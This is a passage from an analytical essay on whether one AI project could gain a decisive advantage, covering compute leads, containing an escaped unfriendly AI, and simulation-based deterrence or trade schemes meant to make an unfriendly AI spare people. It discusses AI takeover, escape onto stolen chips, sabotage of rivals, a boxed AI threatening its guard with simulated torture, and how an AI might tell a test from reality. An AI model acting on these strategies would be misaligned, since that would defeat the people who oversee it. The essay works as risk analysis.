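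The follower still reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the leader has three months to do something the follower can't undo. It could sabotage the follower's data centres in that time, if it were good enough at hacking, but it couldn't build an army of robots from nothing.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that one project could win even if AI improved gradually. Kokotajlo later said the argument contained a big mistake. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on his cases, but it can't show how large a gap must be to be decisive.

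### When more chips beat an earlier start

So far we have assumed that the follower has as much hardware as the leader had at the same stage. But a project that crosses the threshold later might have far more chips, which can make up for worse software.

The lead that extra chips can offset depends on how fast software is improving. The middle column below gives the lead that a follower can offset with twice as many chips. The last column gives the software lead that a developer with 11% of the world's AI compute, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, would need to do as much AI work as everyone else's chips combined.

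| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Lead offset by twice the chips | Lead needed to match everyone else with 11% of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 23 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| 1,000-fold | 5 weeks | 3.6 months |
| 100,000-fold | 3 weeks | 2.2 months |

The lead a company needs depends on how much a shortage of compute limits research. If the shortage barely limits it, software can improve at the rates in the lower rows. Having twice the chips is then worth only a few weeks, and a lead of two to four months could let one company do more AI work than the rest of the world. If the shortage keeps progress near its present pace, the upper rows apply, and the company would need a lead of a year or two to do the same.

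A follower with more chips can run more experiments, so it may catch up in software as well. In the equation that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, doubling research compute makes software progress about 1.4 times as fast. A project three months behind, with as many researchers as the leader and twice the research compute, would catch up in about eight months if both kept a steady pace.

An AI that escapes with few chips would be in the worst position to outgrow everyone else. To do as much AI work as OpenAI could with its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, an AI with only a thousand would need software about 1,700 times as efficient as OpenAI's. That is a lead of more than three years if efficiency grows tenfold a year, and nearly eight months even if it grows 100,000-fold a year. The AI would also have to make all that progress with only a thousand chips for its experiments. It could still do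 serious damage, because a destructive plan may not need that much AI work.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who want a careful project to win should make sure it has the smartest researchers if better algorithms matter more than hardware, and the most computing power if hardware matters more.

### The leads in late 2026

The top companies' models are close in capability. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The three-point gap corresponds to about 1.6 times the effective compute, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate.

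Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind either. Raschka compared the best ones available on 3 December with the first public model from a closed developer to reach the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out in November. Several other flagship open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months, on both Epoch's index and METR's measure of task length.

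These lags may understate how far behind open-weight models are. When Epoch AI gave models realistic tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the best closed models handled fairly well. The lag is also longer in hacking, the skill that matters most for an attack on a rival. It was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

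Raschka warns that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models. METR was observing Mythos 5.2 at least 47 days before its release. If Anthropic had a similar head start with Fable 5.1, the model Kimi matched, Kimi was about 140 days behind what Anthropic had internally. At the recent rate of progress, this widens the gap from 1.8 times to 2.4 times. Companies can also use their own models far more heavily than customers can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference in compute at roughly 10,000 times.

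No company comes near to having most of the hardware. The latest estimates from Epoch AI are for the end of 2025, and the shares below assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
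| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI, and the order has probably changed since then. By one estimate, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026.

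A company's total compute is also a poor guide to how much it has for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If Anthropic used two-thirds of its chips for research at the end of 2025 and OpenAI used half, they had nearly equal research compute, at about 0.8 million and 0.9 million H100-equivalents respectively.

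The best Chinese model trails the best public model by only three months, although Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. This supports Hanson's view that followers can catch up with fewer resources by copying. But copying may only let a follower match the leader's latest public model.

### Copying, theft and governments

Self-improvement might even help followers. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, the economist imagines that OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead, without having paid to develop the models in between.

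A leader could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself and selling weaker ones, as several people pointed out in reply to Whitfill. It could also limit how much each customer can use its models, since automated research takes a lot of computing. OpenAI already hides the full written reasoning of its models so that competitors can't train on it, and it claims that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs. But a company that keeps its best model private loses sales, and it needs that revenue to buy chips.

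Secrecy doesn't help if someone steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. The theft would eliminate the leader's advantage in models overnight. *The Free World Must Prevail* makes this point about China and the United States, and argues that American laboratories need much better security. But the thief wouldn't get the leader's chips. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only a tenth as many copies, so theft matters most when hardware isn't scarce. Theft could also spread an unfriendly AI, because a stolen model keeps its goals as well as its abilities.

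The leading companies also depend on others for their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and Anthropic's suppliers include Google and SpaceX, which build competing models. According to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a report for a Chinese business news site, either side can cancel SpaceX's contract with Anthropic with 90 days' notice. An AI that was three months ahead might lose part of its computing power before it could use its lead.

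Governments have even more control, since they have armies and can cut off a data centre's electricity. A decisive strategic advantage has to work against them as well as against other companies. They might also take over the leading project, in which case the winner would be a state. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and still could not make the Soviet Union do what it wanted. Superintelligence might be easier to use against a rival than a nuclear bomb, since it could disable weapons without killing anybody. But a government would still have to decide to use it, and do so before the other side caught up.

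### Could a friendly AI that came second contain an unfriendly one?

Suppose an unfriendly AI crosses the threshold first, and a friendly one with ten times as many chips crosses three months later. The first table gives the factors by which the unfriendly AI's software could have improved by then. If software improves tenfold a year, the friendly AI can initially do 5.6 times as much AI work as the unfriendly one. If software improves a thousandfold a year, the friendly AI can do 1.8 times as much, and if it improves 100,000-fold, only about half as much.

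A further handicap for the friendly AI is that a careful project may require it to prove that every change it makes to itself will leave its goals intact. Yudkowsky expected this to cause a large delay, possibly even for a project with more hardware and better researchers. The unfriendly AI might also prevent anyone from building the friendly one, for example by sabotaging its training.

The friendly AI's chances of containing an unfriendly AI depend heavily on where the unfriendly AI is running. If the unfriendly AI has escaped onto rented or stolen chips, the friendly AI can help people find those chips and switch them off. If the unfriendly AI is running the leading company's research with everyone's approval, it probably has more chips than the friendly AI, and people would first have to believe that it needed containing.

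Defending software can take far more compute than attacking it. Suppose an attacker has a data centre like Colossus 1, which has about 2% of the AI compute that was running at the end of 2025. If the defenders devote a fifth of everyone else's chips to stopping the attacker, they have about ten times as much compute. Suppose also that the software they protect has 50 security holes, and that both sides search for them. With ten times the effort, the defenders find any given hole first, and repair it, ten times out of eleven. But if the attacker needs only one hole, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one before the defenders do. To get that chance below 5%, the defenders would need about a thousand times the attacker's effort.

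If the defence has five layers, with ten of the 50 holes in each, and the attacker needs a hole in every layer, its chance of getting through falls from 99% to about 9%, with no more compute on the defenders' side. The calculation assumes that the defenders repair each hole immediately and that the layers are independent, which is rare in real systems. Still, it suggests that a defender with more compute can win if people have built the systems sensibly beforehand, but will probably lose if one mistake is enough to let the attacker in.

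Timing helps the defenders too. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, maintainers of important software have about half a year to search it for vulnerabilities with the best closed models before anyone can download a model that hacks equally well. This head start doesn't protect them from an unfriendly AI inside a leading company, which would be as good at hacking as any model they had.

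Physical attacks are harder to stop with computing power. If an AI released a dangerous virus, a friendly AI might design a vaccine within days, but factories would still have to make billions of doses. The friendly AI would also have to work within the law and wait for people's permission.

Coming first wouldn't make a friendly AI safe either. If the recent pattern continued, anyone could download a model with similar scores a few months later, and somebody would give one a harmful goal or remove its safeguards. The friendly AI would have to use those months to strengthen the world's defences, or stop other people from building or running such models, which would require something close to a decisive strategic advantage. If it only defended, it might have to share the world with many other AIs. Yudkowsky didn't think that would necessarily be a disaster for people. He noted that if one AI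 in a million were friendly and all of them shared the universe equally, people would get a millionth of it, which is still an enormous amount.

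## Simulation as a threat or an offer to an unfriendly AI

If an unfriendly AI wins the race, nobody can force it to spare people. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people might still influence it by promising in advance what a friendly AI would do if it won instead. His proposal works like the threat from Armstrong's boxed AI, except that the AI, rather than a human, has to wonder whether its world is real.

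*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes and explains Nelson's proposal. Nelson imagined two futures, one in which people build a friendly AI and one in which they build an unfriendly one. He promised that in the first, the friendly AI would run copies of the unfriendly AI in a simulated world where they seem to have won. The friendly AI would switch off any copy that wiped out the simulated people and let any copy that spared them go on pursuing its goal.

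Suppose an unfriendly AI that has just taken over the world wants only to finish one enormous calculation. It could work faster if it converted the Earth into computers. But a simulated copy would see exactly what the AI sees, so the AI could not tell whether it was the copy, and a copy that converted the Earth would never finish. A calculation is a convenient example because it is still done even if it is done inside a simulation.

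Nelson also said that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one, in case he had chosen the wrong promise. Turchin notes that the unfriendly AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model it, or that anyone would have built a friendly AI at all. Nelson called the idea a possible last line of defence. He thought it would probably fail, but had a large enough chance of success to be worth trying.

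### How many copies it takes

Let p be the probability that a friendly AI wins and q the probability that an unfriendly one does. If the friendly AI wins, it runs N simulations in which an unfriendly AI seems to have won. An AI that finds itself victorious should then put the probability that it is in a simulation at

pN / (pN + q)

With p = 0.01, q = 0.99 and N = 1,000, this is 10/10.99, or about 91%. In a hundred such races, unfriendly AIs really win 99 and a friendly AI wins one. The friendly AI then runs a thousand simulations, so simulated unfriendly victors outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

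| Chance of a friendly victory | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 1 million simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 50% |

If a friendly victory becomes ten times less likely, the friendly AI can make up for it by running about ten times as many simulations. So if simulations take little computing power, even a small chance of a friendly victory could affect what an unfriendly AI does.

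The formula assumes that the AI gives equal weight to every situation that would look the same from the inside. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this assumption in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message. Its senders have made an exact duplicate of him, in surroundings that look just like his, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Nelson came across the paper after making his own proposal. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he notes that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

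Elga's case is simpler than Nelson's because Dr. Evil and his duplicate both exist. In Nelson's proposal, the real unfriendly AI and its copies belong to different futures, and perhaps only one of those futures happens. An AI could accept everything Elga says and still reason that a friendly AI had a 1% chance of winning, so the chance of being in a simulation is 1% no matter how many simulations the friendly AI would run. To get 91%, it must also assume that it is more likely to be in a future that contains more copies of it, which philosophers disagree about. It doesn't need this assumption if both outcomes happen somewhere, for example on different planets in a large enough universe. Then p and q are the shares of civilizations in which each side wins.

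The AI's decision also depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose that sparing people costs a real AI an amount c, and that each simulated AI that spares them gets a reward R. An AI that wants as much as possible in total should spare people if

p × N × R > q × c

N × R is the total that the friendly AI gives. With p = 0.01, this total has to be more than 99 times what the unfriendly AI loses by sparing people. If it loses one planet, the friendly AI could give it a tenth of a planet in each of a thousand simulations, or a hundred planets in one. The single large reward would also persuade an AI that puts the chance of being in a simulation at only 1%. For an AI like this, the number of simulations matters much less than the size of the reward.

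### From deterrence to trade

People who discussed Nelson's idea later reworked it into a trade between the two AIs. The friendly AI and the unfriendly AI never meet, since each exists only if the other loses. But each might be able to predict the other's behavior, and each might prefer that whichever one wins be generous to the other. Writers on decision theory call this "acausal trade" because neither AI can causally affect the other.

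The deal resembles insurance. Suppose the friendly AI has a 10% chance of winning, and the unfriendly AI wants paperclips and values every planet equally. Under the deal, the unfriendly AI leaves people the Earth if it wins, and the friendly AI sets aside ten planets for paperclips if it wins. On average the unfriendly AI gives up 0.9 planets and gains 1.0, a slight net gain. People benefit greatly, because they care about the Earth far more than about ten distant planets out of billions.

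An AI that has already won might decide that it owes nothing, like a homeowner who refuses to pay the insurance premium after learning that the house didn't burn down. The trade works only with an AI that sticks to the policy it would have chosen before it knew who would win. Simulations could also persuade a more selfish AI, because it might be in a simulation and would then receive the reward.

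Other versions work without a friendly AI built by people. Turchin describes Bostrom's 2016 "Hail Mary" approach, in which people who can't give their AI good goals try to make it want what other AIs elsewhere in the multiverse would want it to do. Turchin's own essay is a message to any future AI, whatever its goals. He argues that an AI should behave well because it can't rule out that somebody is testing it, and that behaving well would take only a millionth of its resources. He estimates that if the AI controlled a galaxy, that millionth would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

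### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) sets out the most detailed version of this idea. Matolcsi proposes that if people get through the race safely and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many civilizations that are about to build powerful AI. When an unfriendly AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators would watch what it does.

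To pass the test, the AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people alone. It must then change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm people and so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much smarter or tries to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it and give it, at most, a server to run on.

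Matolcsi would give the AI a smaller reward the more people it killed while taking over, but would still give it two planets if it left some people alive and free. The AI could earn ten more by improving the Earth in ways that its inhabitants didn't object to.

A real unfriendly AI would conquer the universe after making the change, and would grow more confident that it was not in a simulation, since nobody would bother to simulate so much. But by then it could no longer harm people. This assumes that the AI can change its own goals reliably and permanently. Matolcsi admits that this amounts to solving the alignment problem, but argues that the AI needs to solve it anyway before it builds smarter successors.

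Matolcsi thinks people could ask for much more from an AI that cared only about surviving or about completing a limited task like the calculation. The simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI that shared human goals and promised to protect the old one. Others can make the same offer, however, which weakens the plan. An unfriendly AI could take over the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and let every copy survive. Matolcsi doesn't know how an AI would weigh that option, but expects it would still leave people alive because doing so would take few resources.

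### What the simulations would cost

A simulation has to run only until the AI makes its choice. Suppose this takes a month and the simulators run eight billion human brains in full, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Simulating the people then takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The AI adds only about 10²⁹ FLOP, even if it uses as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world today. A thousand such simulations would take today's chips about 13,000 years, but Bradbury's planet-sized computer could finish them in about twenty billionths of a second.

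The simulators can't leave out the AI's own thinking, because the AI can check its results. If an AI turned a whole planet into a computer before deciding, simulating it would take a computer of about the same size. This is one reason Matolcsi's rules require the AI to commit early. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, Matolcsi's fallback is that the simulators could let life evolve on real planets, surround them with fake stars, and wait for the inhabitants to build an AI. This would take an extremely long time, but it would need no more planets than Matolcsi already plans to give away.

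Matolcsi would prefer the simulated people to be actors from outside the simulation, or to behave like people without being conscious. If neither is possible without the AI noticing, Matolcsi thinks the simulators should give them an afterlife good enough that they end up glad to have existed. The AI may also be conscious, which is partly why Matolcsi offers a server even to AIs that fail.

The reward for the AI would probably take more resources than any other part of the offer, and its size depends on how much the AI loses by sparing people. An AI that expects to get billions of galaxies would lose almost nothing by giving up one planet, but keeping the Earth habitable would also stop it from using the planet as a factory to start spreading through space sooner. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out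 of reach each year. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose no more than one part in a hundred million from a year's delay.

| Chance of a friendly victory | Payment needed if sparing people costs one part in 100 million | Payment needed if it costs 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A ten-millionth of the friendly AI's universe | 9% |
| 1% | A millionth | 99% |
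| 0.01% | A ten-thousandth | More than everything |
| 0.0001% | 1% | More than everything |

By Matolcsi's estimate, an unfriendly AI would give up so little by sparing people that a friendly AI could compensate it even if the friendly AI's chance of winning had been one in a million. Oliver Habryka, commenting on the post as "habryka", thinks the unfriendly AI would give up more than this, because until its control is secure, people might build another AI or find some other way to stop it. If it would give up as much as 1% of everything it could get, a friendly AI could compensate it only if friendly victories are fairly common.

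### Reasons an AI might refuse

An unfriendly AI could try to avoid this problem by changing itself to ignore such promises, ideally before it learns anything about the world. If the friendly AI's simulations show only AIs that have already done this, there is no point in making the promise. But the friendly AI might simulate them anyway, which makes the change risky.

Suppose the AI with the enormous calculation has a 99% chance of finishing if it takes the Earth and a 90% chance if it spares people. If it thinks there is a 91% chance that it is in a simulation, ignoring the promise cuts its chance of finishing to about 9%, so it would do better to stay open to the deal. The AI gains by ignoring the promise only if it puts the chance of being in a simulation below about 9%.

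A more principled reason to ignore such promises is that an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them, so a sensible AI might refuse them all. Soares made this objection in the essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Nelson's original proposal looks much like a threat, since the friendly AI creates a copy and then switches it off for misbehaving. Matolcsi agrees that people shouldn't threaten AIs, but says that the promise of planets is an offer, because a paperclip maximizer has more paperclips if simulators sometimes give it planets than if there are no simulators. That holds for most goals, but Soares points out that it fails for an AI that cares about how well things go for the average copy of itself. This AI would be worse off if people created lots of copies that had only a server each, so for it the offer is still a threat.

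Some AIs may want things that a simulation can't provide. A paperclip maximizer might not count simulated paperclips, and Nelson worried about goals that explicitly refer to things outside any simulation. Matolcsi would handle most such cases by offering real planets. In the harder case of an AI whose goals are so horrible that nobody should give it a planet, he hopes to negotiate a substitute. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might accept thirty planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. There may be no acceptable deal with some AIs, and Matolcsi acknowledges that they would destroy the Earth.

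The AI might also notice that its world is fake, so N in the formula should include only simulations it can't tell from reality. If it can spot a flaw in 999 of a thousand, the 91% falls to about 1%. However, the simulators control everything the AI sees and could even interfere with its thinking. The AI has also never seen a world that it knows to be real, so it doesn't know how much detail a real world should have. And under Matolcsi's rules, an AI that starts running tests has already failed. A mature superintelligence might still find a way to tell, so the scheme is aimed at an AI that has only just become able to take over.

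Finally, an AI could understand the argument and give it little weight. If it values a reward from unseen simulators at a thousandth of its face value, they can offer a thousand times as much. With p = 0.01 and one planet for the AI to give up, the offer rises from 99 planets to 99,000, which a civilization with billions of galaxies could still provide. But no offer is large enough for an AI that gives such rewards no weight. Nelson suggested that this could happen because the AI's reasoning was faulty, because its makers had programmed it to assume that its world is real, or because it had evolved to act on that assumption when doing so was useful. Matolcsi thinks an AI that couldn't follow the argument would probably not be able to take over the world, but concedes that some people are brilliant at politics and would never take the argument seriously.

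An AI could also accept the argument too late. Nelson's first worry was that it might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Even an AI that had thought about them might kill many people while taking over, if it was racing against other AIs. In Matolcsi's scheme, it would lose a few planets for these deaths, a small loss compared with a better chance of winning the universe.

### How well must the winners guess?

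One reader of Matolcsi's post objected that there are too many possible AIs to reward. If describing an unfriendly AI's goals takes 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of goals. Giving ten planets to an AI with each set would take more planets than the observable universe is likely to contain.

But the friendly AI can choose at random from the AIs that people might have built, instead of rewarding all of them. Suppose there are K equally likely goals. For each goal, the chance of a real victory is q/K and the expected number of simulations is pN/K. K cancels, so the probability of being in a simulation is still pN/(pN + q). The friendly AI rewards only the AIs it chooses, so the total reward doesn't grow with the number of goals.

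Soares raised a harder version of the objection, which is that inventing a plausible civilization is much easier than picking out one that actually existed. If the simulators choose from a thousand times as many AIs as could really have arisen, only one simulation in a thousand is of an AI that could be real. With p = 0.01 and N = 1,000, an AI that knew it was of a kind that could really have arisen would then put the chance of being in a simulation at 1% instead of 91%. Each additional bit of uncertainty about the AIs halves the simulators' influence. A thousandfold error is only about ten bits, and Soares thought the true figure could easily be 50 bits, or even 1,000.

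Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. It may know the name of the person who built it and the strength of gravity on its planet, but it can't know whether those details belong to a history that really happened. In a simple case, there are only two AIs, a real one that wants paperclips and a simulated one that wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of the two is simulated, but not which. If the simulated one can earn ten planets by giving up one, both should give up a planet, even though the simulators got the real AI's goal completely wrong.

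The two men began to negotiate a bet on who was right, but Soares conceded before they agreed on terms. He accepted that his argument about guessing the AI's goals was wrong, provided that the AI can't find a predictable difference between real and simulated AIs. He also accepted that simulators could avoid guessing by watching real alien civilizations until one was about to launch an unfriendly AI.

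Another commenter, dxu, objected that a perfect reasoner could work out which histories were likely to happen naturally and which only a simulator would invent, so it would know when it was real. Soares agreed that this makes it hard to fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi's reply therefore seems right about an AI that has just taken over and knows little more than its makers did, but doubtful about one that has had time to work out how civilizations develop.

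### A chance that may not be there

Soares's other main objection is about p. An estimate that people have a 20% chance of building a friendly AI may only reflect our ignorance of whether the problem is easy enough that nearly all worlds like ours succeed or so hard that nearly all fail. It need not mean that 20% of those worlds succeed. An unfriendly AI that had just won would have good evidence that the problem was hard. It might then conclude that almost nobody in a position like ours succeeds, so there would be hardly anyone to reward it.

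He put this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. If a friendly victory required 75 even-odds quantum events to go the right way, people would win in only one branch in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave up their whole universe in exchange, they would struggle to get one star for people in the losing branches.

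Matolcsi answered that the chance of survival need not be counted only from the present. The AI only has to believe that some civilization roughly like ours succeeded, and that civilization could have diverged from ours 200 years ago. Ryan Greenblatt added an argument based on Soares's own career. Which child a couple conceives depends on tiny accidents, so Soares might easily never have been born. If his work makes even a one in ten billion difference to whether people survive, the chance of survival, counted from before his birth, must be far higher than one in 4 × 10²². Greenblatt suggested that if Soares's work makes less difference than that, he might do better to work on something else.

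Soares agreed that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they had started fifty years ago, but guessed that 75 starting today would not be. He also thought that survivors from such distant branches would have many lost civilizations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. This is a fair point about who would rescue us, but it matters less if survivors choose at random and ours has the same chance as any other. The simulators could also make it harder for an AI to rely on its low estimate of p by simulating unusually incompetent civilizations. An AI with incompetent makers would then still suspect that more competent people were watching.

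### Whether anyone would keep the promise

The winners of the race would have to keep their side of the deal long after the danger had passed. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written a good deal on decision theory, doubted that anyone today could commit them to it. He compared the commitment to a child's promise to spend all his future money on comic books, which he would ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on toys. Dai wasn't persuaded, because people who wanted to fill the universe with happy lives might care about every planet.

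Some people might object on principle, since the ten planets could have been full of people. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of happiness, should think it a bad deal to give up ten planets in one future to save one in another. Matolcsi mainly wants the deal to keep friends and their children from dying, and a few people with that motive could give up the planets from their own share.

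The promise can still work if the AI doubts it. If the winners keep it with probability k, the AI should use p × k in place of p. If they keep it only one time in ten, they have to give the AI ten times as much when they do. Another commenter, Buck, advised against any firm commitment, because agents that make binding promises of this kind might be open to blackmail. He thought it was enough to promise to consider the idea carefully later. After reading the comments, Matolcsi settled for promising to support the scheme unless a serious and currently unknown objection turns up.

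An AI that considers friendly simulators would, by the same reasoning, consider simulators with other goals, such as paperclip maximizers that reward young AIs for making paperclips, or the descendants of intelligent crows that reward kindness to crows. If there are enough of them, their offers might cancel out or outbid ours. Matolcsi expects few of them to care about the Earth specifically, so people should be able to outbid the rest for that one planet. Soares is less hopeful. He thinks the scheme amounts to an AI saving copies of people and selling them to any aliens that will buy them, some of which might want people for very strange purposes.

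An unfriendly AI could also run simulations after winning. Lucius Bushnaq argued that it could run far more of them than people could, because it wins far more often. If it ran a thousand for each real victory, the 91% chance of being in a simulation run by a friendly AI would fall to about 1%. This would sway an AI that cares only about which kind of copy it is likely to be. It wouldn't sway a paperclip maximizer, because the extra simulations don't change how many planets a friendly AI would give it. If the unfriendly winner rewarded its own copies with paperclips, those would be paperclips it was going to make anyway.

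The deal doesn't make it less important for a friendly AI to win. Habryka described it as a multiplier on success. Everything people could offer an unfriendly AI comes from the futures in which people win, so the best way to strengthen the deal is to make those futures more likely.

### Simulations to protect people

The same method can protect a person from an AI's threat. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that Dave, the guard, promise to ask any friendly AI he helps create to simulate him many times in exactly this situation. Every copy that refuses to open the box would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life.

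Suppose the boxed AI can simulate and torture a million copies of Dave. Dave promises a party to a trillion simulated copies of himself, and there is a 1% chance that a friendly AI will one day keep his promise. On average, ten billion copies will get a party and one million will face torture. If Dave counts copies the way the threat requires, his chance of being one of the boxed AI's victims falls from almost certain to about 1 in 10,000.

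Simulating a trillion five-minute conversations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain would take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or ten weeks on all of today's AI chips. Giving each copy fifty years of bliss would take about 10³⁶ FLOP, which is far out of reach today, but a planet-sized computer could do it in a couple of microseconds. Dave also has an advantage over the boxed AI because he could let a friendly AI scan his brain, if anyone learns how to do that in his lifetime, while the boxed AI knows him only through a text terminal.

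The promise won't help everyone. If Dave thinks a thousand years of torture is more than 10,000 times as bad as the reward is good, he should still open the box. The reward won't reassure people who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. The promise also requires somebody to build a friendly AI and trust it with enormous power, and it is strange for Dave to rely on that while guarding an AI that nobody trusts.

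The boxed AI could reply by threatening to torture even more copies if it ever escapes and takes over. Each side could then keep raising the number of copies it says it will simulate, using computing power that neither has yet. If an unfriendly AI is 99 times as likely to win the race, and either winner could run the same number of simulations, the expected number of tortured copies is 99 times that of happy ones. So Dave's promise is a good defence against an AI that has only the hardware in its box, but a poor one against an AI that will probably win the race anyway.

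Dave would do better to refuse all such threats, whatever the numbers are. If the AI can predict that he will refuse, it gains nothing by making the threat or carrying it out. An unfriendly AI could adopt the same policy towards Nelson's friendly AI and ignore the danger that someone might switch it off, but it would have no such reason to turn down an offer of ten planets.
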